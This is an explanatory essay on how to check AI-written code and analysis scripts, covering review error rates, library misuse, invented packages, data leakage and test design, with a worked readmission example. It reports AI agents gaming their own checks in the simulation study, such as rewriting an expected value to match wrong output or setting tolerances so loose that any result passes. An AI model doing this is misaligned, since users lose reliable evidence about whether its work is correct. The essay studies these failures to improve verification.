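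Reviewers also disagree about whether machine-written code is correct. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) cites a study by Le and others in which 35 professional developers judged 189 automatically generated bug fixes. Five developers judged each fix, and all five agreed on only 118 (62%). On the rest, at least one developer must have been wrong or unsure.

According to research cited in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), many AI-written changes in ordinary software projects get no review, and the people involved are often directing the AI instead of checking its code independently. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) studied 278,790 review conversations and found that when people do review AI-written code, they exchange 11.8% more rounds of comments than for human-written code. The extra rounds could mean that reviewers are more careful or that the code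 has more problems, but they don't show how many errors reviewers miss.

### Why tidy code is harder to check

A struggling programmer often leaves signs of it, such as a vague variable name, leftover code from an abandoned attempt, or a comment that something needs fixing. These signs are unreliable, but they help a reviewer with little time decide where to look. But an AI model usually writes a wrong guess in the same neat style as a routine step, with a clear name and a confident comment.

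*Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* (Spinellis, 2026) argues that faults are harder to notice in AI-generated code. People err in many ways, and a reviewer who thinks differently from the author can often spot the mistakes. A language model produces likely sequences of words and symbols, so its code tends to look right even when it is wrong. Spinellis adds that programmers normally have to understand a program before they can change it, but someone who asks an AI for the change can approve it without understanding the program or the change.

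There is limited direct evidence that the good appearance of AI-written code hides problems. *More Code, Less Reuse* (Huang, 2026) found that AI-written changes repeated existing code more often than human-written ones, yet reviewers' comments on them were more neutral or positive. This fits the idea, but repetition makes code harder to maintain without necessarily making its results wrong. AI-written code is also not always tidy. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025) compared more than 500,000 samples and found that the AI-written ones were generally simpler but contained more unused code and leftover debugging.

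There is better evidence that comments don't help much. In Kaufman and Murali's experiment, programmers were no more accurate with comments that described an assertion exactly than with no comment. When comments left out part of what the assertion did, programmers judged 54% of the assertions correctly, compared with 63% with no comment, and were more confident. The difference in accuracy may be due to chance, but programmers were reliably less accurate with incomplete comments than with exact ones.

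A name can mislead in the same way. *An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories* (2026) summarises earlier research which found that an early code-writing model sometimes used names that suggested the wrong algorithm. If a table is called "unique_patients", a reader may not check whether each patient appears only once.

### What carries over to AI-written work

The limits of human readers probably carry over to AI-generated formulas and code, because these limits don't depend on who wrote the work. People miss a large share of errors in spreadsheets, human-written programs and AI-written assertions, and they are often too confident about the result. They find familiar patterns more easily than unfamiliar ones and have particular trouble noticing what is missing. The 49% catch rate for AI-written assertions is close to what Galletta and colleagues found for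 spreadsheets.

The average catch rates are less likely to carry over to AI-generated work because AI makes a different mix of errors. Many spreadsheet errors are slips, such as pointing to the wrong cell, and readers catch simple slips best. Better AI models make fewer low-level mistakes, so a larger share of their errors concern logic or the meaning of the data. Readers will probably catch a smaller share of these models' errors. The AI's work could still be more reliable, because it may contain fewer errors in total.

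Human error rates, such as the 2% to 4% of a programmer's lines that contain an error, can't be used to estimate how often a current model makes errors. An agent may also have tested and corrected its code several times before anyone reads it.

The amount of code also differs. At 100 lines an hour, inspecting the 21,000-line tool that Leith studied would take 210 hours, or more than five working weeks for one person. A team that inspects human code can also start with an explanation from a colleague who knows what each part is for. An AI can explain its code, but the explanation may contain the same misunderstanding as the code, or a new factual error, as some of Claude's replies did in Leith's study.

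Many of the experiments also used short material that contained everything a reader needed to find the errors. In a data analysis, some of the necessary facts are in the data files or in the analyst's head.

### Reading the readmission script

The central lines of the readmission script might look like this in Python, with all five faults present:

```python
# Add contact details to each admission
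data = admissions.merge(contacts, on="patient_id")

# Mean cost per admission, in dollars
mean_cost = data["cost"].mean()

# Flag readmissions within 30 days
data["readmitted"] = (data["days_to_return"] < 30).astype(int)

# Estimate the effect of the follow-up call
result = smf.ols("readmitted ~ call", data=data).fit()
```

The code is short and clear, and every comment describes what the analyst wanted. Only the boundary fault is visible as a wrong symbol, "< 30" instead of "<= 30". In Braz and colleagues' experiment, 52% of reviewers found a similar ordinary bug. Someone skimming a longer script would probably do worse, particularly because the comment above the line says "within 30 days", which makes the line look correct.

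The merge line causes the join fault, but someone who reads only the code can't tell that it's wrong, because it would be correct if each patient appeared only once in the contacts table. An experienced analyst may recognise merges as a common source of duplicates, much as reviewers recognised SQL injection, and check the table.

Readers also cannot detect the unit fault without outside knowledge. The calculation of the mean is correct except for a missing division by 100, and the comment labels the result as dollars. If the column were named "cost_cents", most readers would notice the contradiction. Because it is named "cost", they would have to check the billing file or its documentation.

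The default fault is that the function in the last line drops rows with missing values unless another option is set. The line doesn't mention missing values, so a reader has no reason to question it without already knowing the function or looking it up.

The last line also contains the omission fault, since it relates readmission only to the phone call. A reader who expects an adjustment for how ill the patients were can see that it is missing, but someone who only checks the line against its comment will accept it. Before opening the script, the analyst could list what the estimate should account for and then look for each item in the code. This resembles the requirement-by-requirement comparison that worked well for Kaufman and Murali's programmers, but it will catch this fault only if illness is on the list.

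## Checking the library calls

Someone without time to read a whole script can still check its library calls, the places where it runs ready-made code from a library. There are usually only a few. The short data-science examples collected for *Detecting and Fixing API Misuses of Data Science Libraries Using Large Language Models* (Galappaththi, Ribeiro and Nadi, 2025) contain a median of six. Library calls also perform many of the main steps of the method, since one call may join two tables and another may fit the statistical model. They are documented, so a reader can look up what they do instead of working it out from the code.

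The check has four steps:

1. List the calls in order, with the settings and data that each one receives.
2. Confirm that each function exists in the installed version of the library.
3. Look up its defaults, the units it expects, whether the order of the data matters, and what it does with missing values.
4. Compare this with what the analysis needs.

The third step takes the most work. NumPy's `sin` function takes an angle in radians, so `sin(30)` gives −0.99, not the 0.5 that someone thinking in degrees would expect. NumPy and pandas, two of the most common Python libraries, calculate the standard deviation differently by default. NumPy divides by the number of values and pandas by one less, so for ten values the results differ by about 5%. Both functions work correctly, but usually only one does what the analyst wants.

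At two minutes per call, checking a script with six library calls would take twelve minutes. Few researchers in O'Brien and colleagues' survey mentioned looking anything up.

### Invented packages and functions

AI models sometimes write code that uses functions or packages (installable libraries) that don't exist. Most of these errors are easy to notice because the program stops when it tries to load the package or call the function.

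In April 2026, Churilov gave five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini, about 40,000 programming questions each (*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, 2026). Depending on the model, 3.6% to 5.0% of the packages it mentioned did not exist. An earlier study of 2024 models found average rates of 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open-source ones. The one open model in the 2026 group did about as well as the commercial ones, but the best models had hardly improved.

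A missing name isn't always an error. Churilov first counted 127 names as invented by all five models, but 26 of them were correct. Python code can load a package under a different name from the one used to install it. For example, scikit-learn is loaded as `sklearn`.

A package can exist and still be unsafe, because anyone can register a name that a model invented and publish malicious code under it. About 1% of the invented names had been registered within six months, and at least 23 package names that the models suggested had previously hosted malware. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) found that half of the names invented by small models running on a user's own computer already existed on PyPI, the main registry of Python packages, as low-quality packages or lookalikes. Such a package may install normally, so the mistake produces no error message and is possibly dangerous. Checking who publishes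 an unfamiliar package before installing it is therefore worthwhile.

Most errors in the lines that load libraries don't involve invented names. *Understanding and Mitigating Library-Related Issues in LLM-Generated Code* (Majdoub, Hamid and colleagues, 2026) examined 100 AI-written files that used fast-changing libraries for building AI applications, and found 228 such errors across 84 of the files. Of these, 93 were attempts to load a real component from the wrong place, 79 were missing lines, and only 28 were attempts to load something that didn't exist. Most of the 228 errors would stop the program. The error rate is probably much lower for older, more stable libraries such as pandas.

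Agents usually repair such errors themselves, but a script can catch an error and continue with a substitute value, so a reader should check what the script does when a call fails.

### Real functions used wrongly

A call can also run normally but do the wrong job. *Identifying and Mitigating API Misuse in Large Language Models* (Zhuo, He and colleagues, 2025), which studied models from 2024, calls this intent misuse. In one example, the code needed the length of a vector to find the farthest point, but the model used NumPy's `abs`, which only removes the minus signs. For the vector (3, −4), `abs` returns (3, 4) instead of the length, 5.

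*AI-Generated Code Issues* (Tufano, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) collects problems that developers had blamed on AI, drawn from changes saved to public projects, shared ChatGPT conversations and interviews with 20 people. The table shows how often three kinds of problem came up.

| Problem | Fixes to saved code | Conversations | Interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| The function or attribute does not exist | 15 | 47 | 6 |
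| The function exists but is the wrong one | 8 | 23 | 5 |
| The function is right but its settings are wrong | 16 | 12 | 4 |

Developers reported 68 cases each of misused and nonexistent functions. Nonexistent functions were more common in the conversations, and misused ones were more common in the saved code. We would expect this if people notice nonexistent functions sooner, but the numbers are small enough that the difference could be due to chance. The table leaves out every misuse that nobody noticed, so misuse is probably more common than these counts suggest.

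In one case, GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, called `selectRelevantChunks` when it should have called `selectChunks`. Both functions existed, and the developer partly blamed "my poor review skills". In another, ChatGPT used 20 as the code for the Caps Lock key. That is the usual code, but in the library the code used, 20 meant the letter T. Tufano and colleagues recommend checking that a function exists, accepts the data and suits the purpose of the call.

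Better models seem to make fewer obvious library errors. In *Can LLMs Solve Science or Just Write Code?*, Baresi, Bianculli and colleagues (2026) had five models write programs that solve physics and chemistry problems with quantum-computing methods, and compared the results with those of trusted programs. On one particle physics problem, library misuse caused 49% of the failures of Qwen3-Coder-480B, an open model, but only 2% of GPT-5.2's. Wrong numerical results made up 33% of the open model's failures and 71% of GPT-5.2's.

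However, Baresi and colleagues identified library misuse from error messages. If a program called a real function with the wrong settings but still ran to the end, they counted the failure as a wrong number instead. GPT-5.2 may therefore have misused libraries much more often than the 2% figure indicates.

None of these studies gives the share of library calls that current models silently misuse. Even if only 2% of calls were wrong, a script with six calls would have an 11% chance of containing at least one error, assuming the errors were independent.

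### Functions that drop missing data

Many library functions leave out missing values by default. Suppose the analyst in the readmission example also wants the mean cost for each ward, but 500 of the 10,000 admissions have no ward recorded because the patients moved between wards. The pandas function `groupby`, which sorts rows into groups, drops those admissions unless the programmer chooses otherwise, and the table of wards would still look complete. If the dropped admissions cost $30,000 each on average, the remaining 9,500 have a mean of $11,053, 8% below the true mean of $12,000.

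Other functions can drop whole columns. Galappaththi and colleagues describe a script that uses scikit-learn's `SimpleImputer` to replace missing values in each column with that column's mean. The second of the two columns is empty, so it has no mean and `SimpleImputer` drops it. The script then crashes when it accesses the second column.

The crash is lucky, because if the table had a third column, that column would have moved into second place and the script would have used it without an error. The script works correctly on any file whose second column contains at least one number, so a successful run on one file doesn't show that it will work on the next.

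### Data leakage

A correct function can also receive the wrong data. Modelers normally fit a predictive model to one part of the data, the training set, and measure its accuracy on the rest, the test set. Data leakage occurs when information from the test set influences the fitting, which can make the model look more accurate than it is.

A common cause of leakage is scaling, in which a script subtracts the mean from each variable and divides by the standard deviation. The script should calculate both numbers from the training set alone, but if it scales the data before splitting them, the test set affects both. Suppose the average admission cost $12,000 in the training year and $15,000 in the test year, with the same number of admissions in each. The script would subtract $13,500, which already reflects the later rise in costs. If it had instead split thousands of similar admissions at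 random, the training and test means would be almost the same and the leak would hardly matter.

Leakage does more damage when a script uses all the data to choose its variables. Among 5,000 variables of noise, about 50 will be related to the outcome at the 0.01 significance level by chance. If the script used the test set when selecting those 50, they will seem to predict the outcomes in the test set too.

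Kapoor and Narayanan found leakage errors affecting 329 papers in 17 fields (cited in *scicode-lint*, Samsonau, 2026). We can't tell from this count what share of papers have the problem, but it shows that many such errors get through peer review.

To find leakage, the reader has to check the order of the calls and which rows each one receives. In scikit-learn, calling `fit_transform` on the full data before `train_test_split` is a warning sign. Looking up each function separately won't reveal leakage, because every function may do exactly what its documentation describes.

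### The Willoughby-Hoye scripts

The order in which a function returns its results can matter too. In 2014, the chemists Patrick Willoughby, Matthew Jansma and Thomas Hoye published Python scripts that predict a molecule's nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) signals. Chemists compare these predictions with measured signals to decide between possible structures.

A flexible molecule can take several shapes. The scripts average the predicted signals over these shapes, giving more weight to shapes with lower energy. The energies and signals come from separate files, so the scripts have to match each energy to the right signal. If one shape has a weight of 80% and a signal at 170, and another has a weight of 20% and a signal at 180, the correct average is 172. A script that swaps the weights gets 178.

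The scripts listed the files with Python's `glob` function and relied on the order of the list. But `glob` returns files in whatever order the operating system supplies them. This happened to be the right order on some computers, but on others the scripts combined the wrong files.

In 2019, Philip Williams's group at the University of Hawaii noticed that the scripts gave different results for the same data on different computers. The differences were less than 1%, too small to catch with a rough estimate but large enough to matter when comparing similar structures. Running the scripts again on the same computer would normally have given the same wrong answer. Sorting the list of files fixed the problem.

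According to Python's documentation, `glob` returns results in arbitrary order, so a reader who looked it up and asked whether order mattered could have found the fault. But the call looks harmless, and many readers would have had no reason to look it up.

### How well automated checkers do

A linter is a program that scans code for known kinds of mistake without running it. Samsonau's linter, scicode-lint, looks for 66 kinds of mistake in scientific Python code, including data leakage. For each kind, a small AI model reads the file and answers a specific question.

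On purpose-made test files, scicode-lint was right 97.7% of the time. Samsonau also ran it on 119 files from 38 published papers, where its precision (the share of its warnings that were correct) was 62%. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, judged whether each warning was correct, so the 62% also depends on its judgement. On papers Samsonau had not used to improve the questions, precision was 54%. For the most serious kinds of mistake, including leakage, only 5 of 21 warnings (24%) were correct.

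Samsonau attributes the fall from 97.7% to 62% to the difference between tidy test files and real code, but the two figures also measure different things. The first is accuracy, which includes every time the linter correctly gave no warning, and the second is precision, which counts only warnings. If the linter ran all 66 checks on each of the 119 files, it ran 7,854 checks in total. It gave 137 warnings, of which 45 were definitely wrong, so only about 0.6% of the checks produced a false alarm. Precision was still low because each kind of mistake is rare, which makes even a few false alarms a large share of the warnings.

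Precision doesn't measure how many mistakes the linter missed, and nobody knows how many the published code contained. The linter caught 85% of 148 errors planted in 50 short AI-written programs. On data-analysis notebooks that people had checked for leakage, it found every case of preprocessing on test data, with a precision of 65%. But it found only 18% of the cases in which the same test data had been used repeatedly, and none in which the training and test sets overlapped. Samsonau notes that rule-based tools designed for a few kinds of leakage can do better, and cites one with 93% precision.

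Galappaththi and colleagues tested whether documentation helps an AI find misused functions, using 38 real misuses and a corrected version of each. Where the documentation contained a relevant rule, Llama 3.1 caught 58% of the misuses from the code alone, and 79% when it also received the rule and a description of the data. About 40% of its warnings were still wrong.

In a more realistic version, GPT-4o had to decide what to look up. It requested documentation 111 times, but only 26 requests were for the function in question, and it did worse than when it received the right information directly. These models are now old, but a human reader also has to work out which calls to suspect. Documentation also has limits, since only 18 of the 38 misuses involved a function with an explicit rule about its use.

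### How well people do

No experiment seems to have measured how many silent errors people catch by looking up the library calls in a data analysis. The closest evidence comes from a 2023 security study by Brun, Lin and colleagues, *Blindspots in Python and Java APIs Result in Vulnerable Code*, in which 129 Python developers, 91 of them professionals, answered questions about short pieces of code. Each developer saw six pieces, four of which used a function with a known trap. For example, the `input` function in Python 2 runs whatever the user types as code, although its name suggests that it only reads text.

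The developers were less likely to answer correctly when the code contained such a function. Experienced professionals made these mistakes as often as relative beginners, and developers who considered the code familiar did no better. The effect was largest in the simplest code, perhaps because people read it less carefully.

This suggests that a reader should look up even familiar functions, since feeling sure about a function is a poor guide to understanding it. But Brun and colleagues studied security problems and did not compare people who looked up every call with people who didn't, so we can't tell from their results what share of errors this check would catch.

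### The calls in the readmission script

The part of the readmission script shown earlier has three calls that matter most.

| Call | Default behaviour | What the analyst should ask |
|---|---|---|
| `merge` | Returns one row for every matching pair and drops rows without a match | Does each patient appear exactly once in the contacts table? |
| `mean` | Skips missing values | Are any costs missing? |
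| `ols` | Drops rows with a missing value in any variable it uses | Do we know for every patient whether they got a call? |

The question about `ols` reveals the default fault if the analyst looks up the right version of the function. The statsmodels library has two. The basic version is documented as not checking for missing values by default. The script uses the version that takes a formula, which drops incomplete rows. An analyst who looked up the basic version could conclude that the script was safe. The number of observations in the model's printed summary would show whether rows had been dropped.

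The join fault is harder to find this way because the documentation for `merge` can't show whether this contacts table contains duplicates. But the documentation does describe a `validate` setting that can stop the script if the identifiers are not unique.

Checking the library calls will probably miss the other three faults. `mean` works the same way for dollars and cents, the boundary fault is in a comparison that the AI wrote itself, and `ols` correctly fits whatever formula it receives, even one that leaves out how ill the patients were.

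## Testing a few cases

Unlike looking up library calls, a test can reveal a fault in a comparison that the AI wrote itself, such as the boundary fault. The person checking runs the code on an input whose correct output they know, then compares the code's output with the correct one. One researcher in O'Brien and colleagues' survey did this with two small mock data files.

A failed test means either the code or the expected answer is wrong. A pass is harder to interpret because it applies only to the inputs the person tried.

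### What a run of passes shows

Suppose a fault gives the wrong output for a share q of the inputs that a program will meet, and the tester picks inputs at random. Each test misses the fault with probability 1 − q, so

probability that n tests all miss the fault = (1 − q)^n

If the fault affects 1% of inputs, ten tests will miss it about 90% of the time (0.99^10). It takes about 300 tests to bring this down to 5%. The table gives the figures for other shares of affected inputs, including those for four of the faults in the readmission example.

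| Share of inputs affected | Chance that 10 random tests miss the fault | Tests needed for a 95% chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (unit fault) | 0% | 1 |
| 12% (default fault) | 28% | 24 |
| 8% (join fault) | 43% | 36 |
| 1% | 90% | 299 |
| 0.5% (boundary fault) | 95% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 99% | 2,995 |

The boundary fault affects only about 50 patients in 10,000, those who return on day 30. The omission fault is not in the table because the script handles each patient's record correctly, and only the comparison between the groups is wrong.

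The same formula gives an upper limit on the failure rate when every test passes. The limit is the rate q at which n tests would all pass 5% of the time. Setting (1 − q)^n = 0.05 and taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − q) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small q, ln(1 − q) is close to −q, so q is about 3/n. The rule of three therefore states that after n random tests without a failure, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. The limit is 1% for 300 tests but 30% for ten (26% without the approximation), so ten passes give little reassurance.

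"95% confidence" means that a program with a higher failure rate would pass all n tests less than 5% of the time. The probability that a particular program is faulty also depends on how common faults were before testing. If a fifth of all programs had a fault affecting 1% of inputs, about 18% of the programs that passed ten random tests would have it.

Both calculations are valid only if the tester recognises every wrong output and the inputs are a random sample of the ones that matter. If the tester notices only half of the wrong outputs, the limit doubles to 6/n. The first ten rows of a file are usually not a random sample, because they may all come from the same ward or week.

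### Choosing an input instead of drawing one at random

A tester who knows where programs tend to go wrong can do much better than random testing. The definition of a readmission has a 30-day limit, so the obvious inputs to try are 29, 30 and 31 days. The faulty script handles days 29 and 31 correctly but gets day 30 wrong. The day-30 test alone finds a fault that would take about 600 random tests to find with 95% probability.

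Random tests are still useful because they can cover cases that people wouldn't think to choose. A few kinds of calculation allow random tests with a provable error bound, but most scripts do not.

### Old benchmarks with too few tests

A program can pass a few tests and still be wrong. HumanEval, an early benchmark for scoring AI models, has 164 short Python tasks with an average of 9.6 tests each. In *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) increased the average to 764. They asked ChatGPT for difficult inputs, automatically generated many small variations of them, and compared each program's output with that of a reference solution. GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% to 76.2%, so 20 of the 145 solutions that had passed the original tests were wrong.

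Most of the 764 tests were unnecessary. Liu and colleagues also made smaller sets by adding a few selected tests to the original ones. The counts in the table, calculated from the published percentages, show how many of GPT-4's 20 wrong solutions each set catches.

| Tests added to the original ones | Average tests per task | Wrong solutions found, of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6 | 0 |
| Enough to run every branch of the code | 11.3 | 4 |
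| Enough to catch small artificial bugs, such as "<" changed to "≤" | 11.4 | 9 |
| Enough to catch the mistakes of other AI models | 13.8 | 16 |
| All three kinds | 16.1 | 17 |
| The full set | 764 | 20 |

Running every branch of a program helped little, because a test can run a faulty line without checking the result that the line affects. Knowing which mistakes other models had made helped far more. A person testing a new script doesn't have a list of such mistakes, but experience with an AI's usual mistakes may help in the same way.

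The reference solutions for 18 of the 164 tasks also had errors. One, meant to check whether a date was valid, rejected the 31st of every month because it was missing a pair of brackets. None of the task's original tests caught this, although the last day of a 31-day month is an obvious boundary to test.

### Newer AI patches that pass their tests

The models in that study are long out of date, but newer studies have found the same problem in larger programs. Most of these studies use SWE-bench Verified, in which an AI must write a patch (a change to existing code) that fixes a reported issue in a real project. The patch counts as correct if it passes tests that come mainly from the project's own fix.

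In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) collected 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests, all from the 30 highest-ranked agents at the end of 2025. They had GPT-5 write additional tests, partly by inventing plausible but wrong patches and looking for inputs that would expose them. Of the 11,041 patches, 2,184 (19.8%) failed the stronger tests.

In one task, a program had to pass a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The original test used the password "secret". Twenty-five patches passed it without converting the password to text, so they would fail if a password was stored as a number. That may seldom happen, and a rejected patch would not necessarily have caused trouble. But when Yu and colleagues examined 100 of the rejected patches, they classed 47 as logic errors, 35 as incomplete fixes, seven as boundary or off-by-one errors, and only seven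 as data type mismatches like the one in the password example.

Stricter tests can also reject correct work. Yu and colleagues found that their new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks required details specific to the project's own fix, and they corrected these tests before reporting the 19.8%. Leaving those tasks out would have lowered the figure to 15.2%. OpenAI makes a similar criticism of the tests that come with real projects, which can be too strict because they were written to check one particular change.

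Disagreement with a reference solution also does not prove an error. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* summarises an audit of 877 patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified. Running all the projects' tests, instead of only the selected ones, showed that 68 were wrong. Comparing the patches with the reference fixes on new inputs found 260 that behaved differently. Researchers examined 77 of these by hand and judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct, but could not decide about the other 51.

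Tests written by an AI are weaker evidence still if the AI also uses them to improve its code. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* also summarises a separate experiment in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet's solutions passed AI-written tests on 229 tasks, but 50 of these solutions failed tests that the model had not seen. After the model revised its code in response to the AI-written tests, 251 solutions passed them, but 64 of these failed the unseen tests. The number of passing solutions therefore rose by 22, and the number of passing solutions that were wrong rose by 14. For GPT-4o, the increases were 22 and 13.

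A test may pass whether or not a change achieved its purpose. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined changes that coding agents wrote to make programs faster and that the projects accepted. In 17 of 28 cases, the tests that came with the change also passed on the old code. This is partly expected, since a faster program should give the same output as before, but such tests don't show that the program became faster. Of 30 changes, 9 produced no significant speedup or made the program slower. Nearly half of the changes also altered the program's behaviour on inputs that the tests didn't cover.

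### Patches that maintainers would reject

METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified review 296 passing AI-written patches. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted years earlier, and did not know which patches came from an AI. They accepted only 68% of the human-written patches, so some rejections reflect personal judgement or changing standards.

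Even after adjusting for this, METR found that the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. The models' success rate was on average 24 percentage points lower when maintainers judged the patches than when the benchmark's tests did. The tests rarely rejected valid patches. In a small additional sample, they did so in only one of 27 tasks.

The maintainers rejected some of the passing patches because they didn't fix the problem and some because they broke other code, but many only because they were poorly styled or didn't follow the project's conventions. The rejections therefore don't show that half of the passing patches gave wrong results. The agents also had just one attempt, whereas human programmers normally revise their work after a review. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025.

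A later benchmark with newer models also judges patches by maintainers' standards. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., June 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 51.8% on 150 tasks and 13.4% on the 50 hardest. Lu, Pan and their colleagues work for Cognition, which sells a coding agent, and they designed the tasks to be difficult. As in METR's study, code can score low even when its output is correct. In one task, Opus 4.8's code printed exactly the right warnings but lost all its points because of how it was written.

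### How agents test their own simulations

Maintainers' standards matter less to someone who only needs a correct number. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026) studied whether AI-written programs give correct numbers in finite element analysis. This method divides an object, such as a metal plate, into small pieces and calculates how they move and deform under load. The study, published in November, had 17 tasks, including calculating how metal hardens when stretched, how thin plates bend and how solid objects vibrate.

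Fifteen models attempted each task five times without running any code. Hamdi and colleagues compared each program's output with that of a reference program on a fixed set of inputs. Claude Fable 5.1 did best, with 87.1% of its programs correct.

The models also wrote tests for the same tasks. A test counted as successful only if it accepted the reference program and rejected faulty versions that the model had not seen. Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded 49.9% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra led with 82.6%. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna wrote correct programs only 54.1% of the time but came third at writing tests, with 74.3%. An AI that is good at writing a program may be much worse at testing it.

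Six of the models then worked as agents that could run and revise their code before submitting it. Each did every task five times with SimpleAgent, a basic set-up that Hamdi and colleagues wrote, and five times with OpenHands, a general coding agent with more tools. Of the 1,020 runs, 926 ended with a program the researchers could evaluate, and 249 of these (27%) were wrong. The agents had usually run tests of their own that passed.

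Hamdi and colleagues looked for weaknesses in how the agents had checked the 249 wrong programs. The checking of a single program could have several weaknesses, so the percentages add up to more than 100%.

| Weakness | Programs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The tests covered too few situations | 182 (73.1%) | GPT-5.6 Sol tested a vibration program only on a cube with sides of length 1. The program failed on a distorted mesh. |
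| The agent relied on generic consistency checks | 175 (70.3%) | GLM-5.2 treated general properties, such as the symmetry of a matrix, as confirmation that its equations were correct. |
| The tests and the code shared an error | 71 (28.5%) | Kimi K3 misinterpreted a property of a metal, and used the same misinterpretation to calculate the expected results. |
| The agent adjusted the test to fit the result | 30 (12.0%) | Kimi K3 replaced a correct expected stress with a calculation that matched its own wrong output. |
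| The agent changed the code after testing it | 15 (6.0%) | GPT-5.6 Luna made a late change that led to a negative total for permanent deformation, which can only grow. |
| The tests allowed too large an error | 11 (4.4%) | GPT-5.6 Luna allowed an error larger than the expected movement, so a program that always returned zero would have passed. |

A cube with sides of length 1 is a convenient but poor test because its side length, face area and volume are all 1, so a formula that confuses them still gives the right answer. Its right angles can also hide errors in how a program handles slanted shapes. Zeros, ones and symmetrical inputs cause similar problems in ordinary data analysis. For example, if every patient in a test file has a cost of $100, the mean will be $100 even if the script counts some patients twice.

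Generic checks test properties that every correct program has, but many wrong programs have them too. Similarly, the readmission rates in the two groups average to the correct overall rate even with the omission fault. In 137 of the 249 cases (55%), an agent both relied on generic checks and tested too few situations.

A shared error is worse in one respect, because more tests of the same kind won't catch it. If Kimi K3 had tested a thousand inputs, it would have compared each wrong result with an expected value that was wrong in the same way.

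These percentages are approximate. Three AI models classified each case using the researchers' categories. They disagreed on at least one label in 145 of the 249 cases, and a fourth model settled those disagreements. Hamdi and colleagues also classified only the incorrect programs. Agents may have relied on generic checks just as often when their programs were correct, so the percentages don't show how much each weakness raises the risk of an error.

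### Giving the tests to a second agent

Many agents had repeated their own mistakes in their tests, so Hamdi and colleagues tried giving coding and testing to separate agents. GPT-6 Astra wrote the program, and Claude Fable 5.1 tested it. The tester had the task description and could run the program but not read it, so it could not copy the coder's reasoning into its tests. Unlike an AI that reviews a finished paper, it could try new inputs at will. It kept its tests from one version of the program to the next, told the coder what had failed, and decided when to submit.

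The programs were correct in 79 of 85 runs, and all six wrong programs came from two of the 17 tasks. Averaged across tasks, the estimated chance that three attempts would all succeed was 88.8%. It was 84.7% when the two models switched roles. When each model worked alone and could not run code, it was 68.8% for GPT-6 Astra and 79.4% for Claude Fable 5.1.

Hamdi and colleagues call this part of the study exploratory, and the results don't show that the separation caused the improvement. They did not test either model as a single agent that could run and revise its own code. The best single agent in the study, Claude Opus 5, reached 78.8%, but it is a different model. Some of the gain may therefore come from stronger models, from running the code at all, or from the extra work that two agents do.

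In one run with the roles reversed, a separate tester exposed an error that the programmer's own check had missed. Claude Fable 5.1 wrote a program for a stretched elastic sheet and checked it against uniform stretching, which has an exact solution. The results agreed to about 11 decimal places. GPT-6 Astra then tried other loads and meshes, and 7 of its 15 tests failed. After a correction, 4 still failed. GPT-6 Astra also moved the whole edge of the sheet by the same distance, which should move every interior point equally, but one ended up in the wrong place. This led Claude Fable 5.1 to an error in a derivative, and the corrected program passed all 27 of the tester's tests as well as the researchers' own.

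The test that exposed the remaining error was generic, since any such program should be able to move an object without deforming it. Generic checks are worth making, as long as nobody treats a pass as proof that the numbers are right.

### Comparing with trusted code

The most direct way to get an expected value from a source other than the author is to run a trusted program on the same input. Gao, Miao and colleagues (2026) did this in *LQCDMASTER* for an agent that writes programs for lattice quantum chromodynamics. In this field, researchers calculate the properties of protons and similar particles by simulating the strong nuclear force on a grid of points in space and time. The agent, based on GPT-5.4, wrote programs for 70 such calculations.

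All 70 programs ran to the end. The agent's automated checks had already caught about half a dozen routine errors, such as arrays with the wrong shape. The researchers then compared each program's output with that of an expert's program for the same calculation. In 63 cases the two agreed to about 12 decimal places. Three differed only in overall sign, because the agent had followed a different convention. The other four were wrong, although they had passed the automated checks and a test run.

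All four were among the 15 most complicated calculations, which involve particles made of three quarks and what happens when something acts on them. In these calculations, one wrong index or sign can give a believable but incorrect result. The agent matched the expert exactly in only 10 of the 15, so the overall success rate of 90% would mislead someone who needed only this kind of calculation.

This check is also slow. An expert needed one to eight hours to write a program that the agent produced in 4 to 11 minutes, so writing a reference program for every task would cancel out most of the time saved. For a new calculation, there may be no trusted program. A faster option is to run the AI's program first on a similar problem that someone has already solved. This works best if the solved problem uses the same complicated steps.

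### Choosing cases for the readmission script

These studies suggest that when there is time for only a few tests, the first inputs to try are boundary values, including every limit in the task's definition, and awkward inputs such as an empty field or a patient who appears twice. They also suggest using different, uneven numbers rather than zeros, ones and repeated values.

The expected answer should come from outside the AI's work, such as from a hand calculation, a published result, a record that someone has already checked, or invented data whose correct answer is known. In Gu and colleagues' study, the analyst who approved the count of returned units had calculated an expected value from the AI's explanation, so that value contained the same mistake. Writing down the expected value before running the code also makes it harder to adjust the test to fit the result.

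A test should also be able to fail. Lu and colleagues require that an agent's tests fail on the original, unfixed code. Someone testing a new script can similarly break a line on purpose, for example by replacing "<=" with ">", and see whether the test fails. If the AI later changes the script, even slightly, the tests need to run again.

Five small tests chosen in this way would reveal all the faults in the readmission script.

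| Fault | Test case | Correct result | Script's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | A real admission whose printed bill is $8,000 | $8,000 | $800,000 |
| Join | Admissions costing $10,000, $20,000 and $30,000, with the third patient listed twice in the contacts table | A mean of $20,000 | A mean of $22,500 |
| Default | Ten admissions, one with no record of whether the patient got a call | All ten used, or a warning | Nine used, with no warning |
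| Boundary | A patient who returns on day 30 | Readmitted | Not readmitted |
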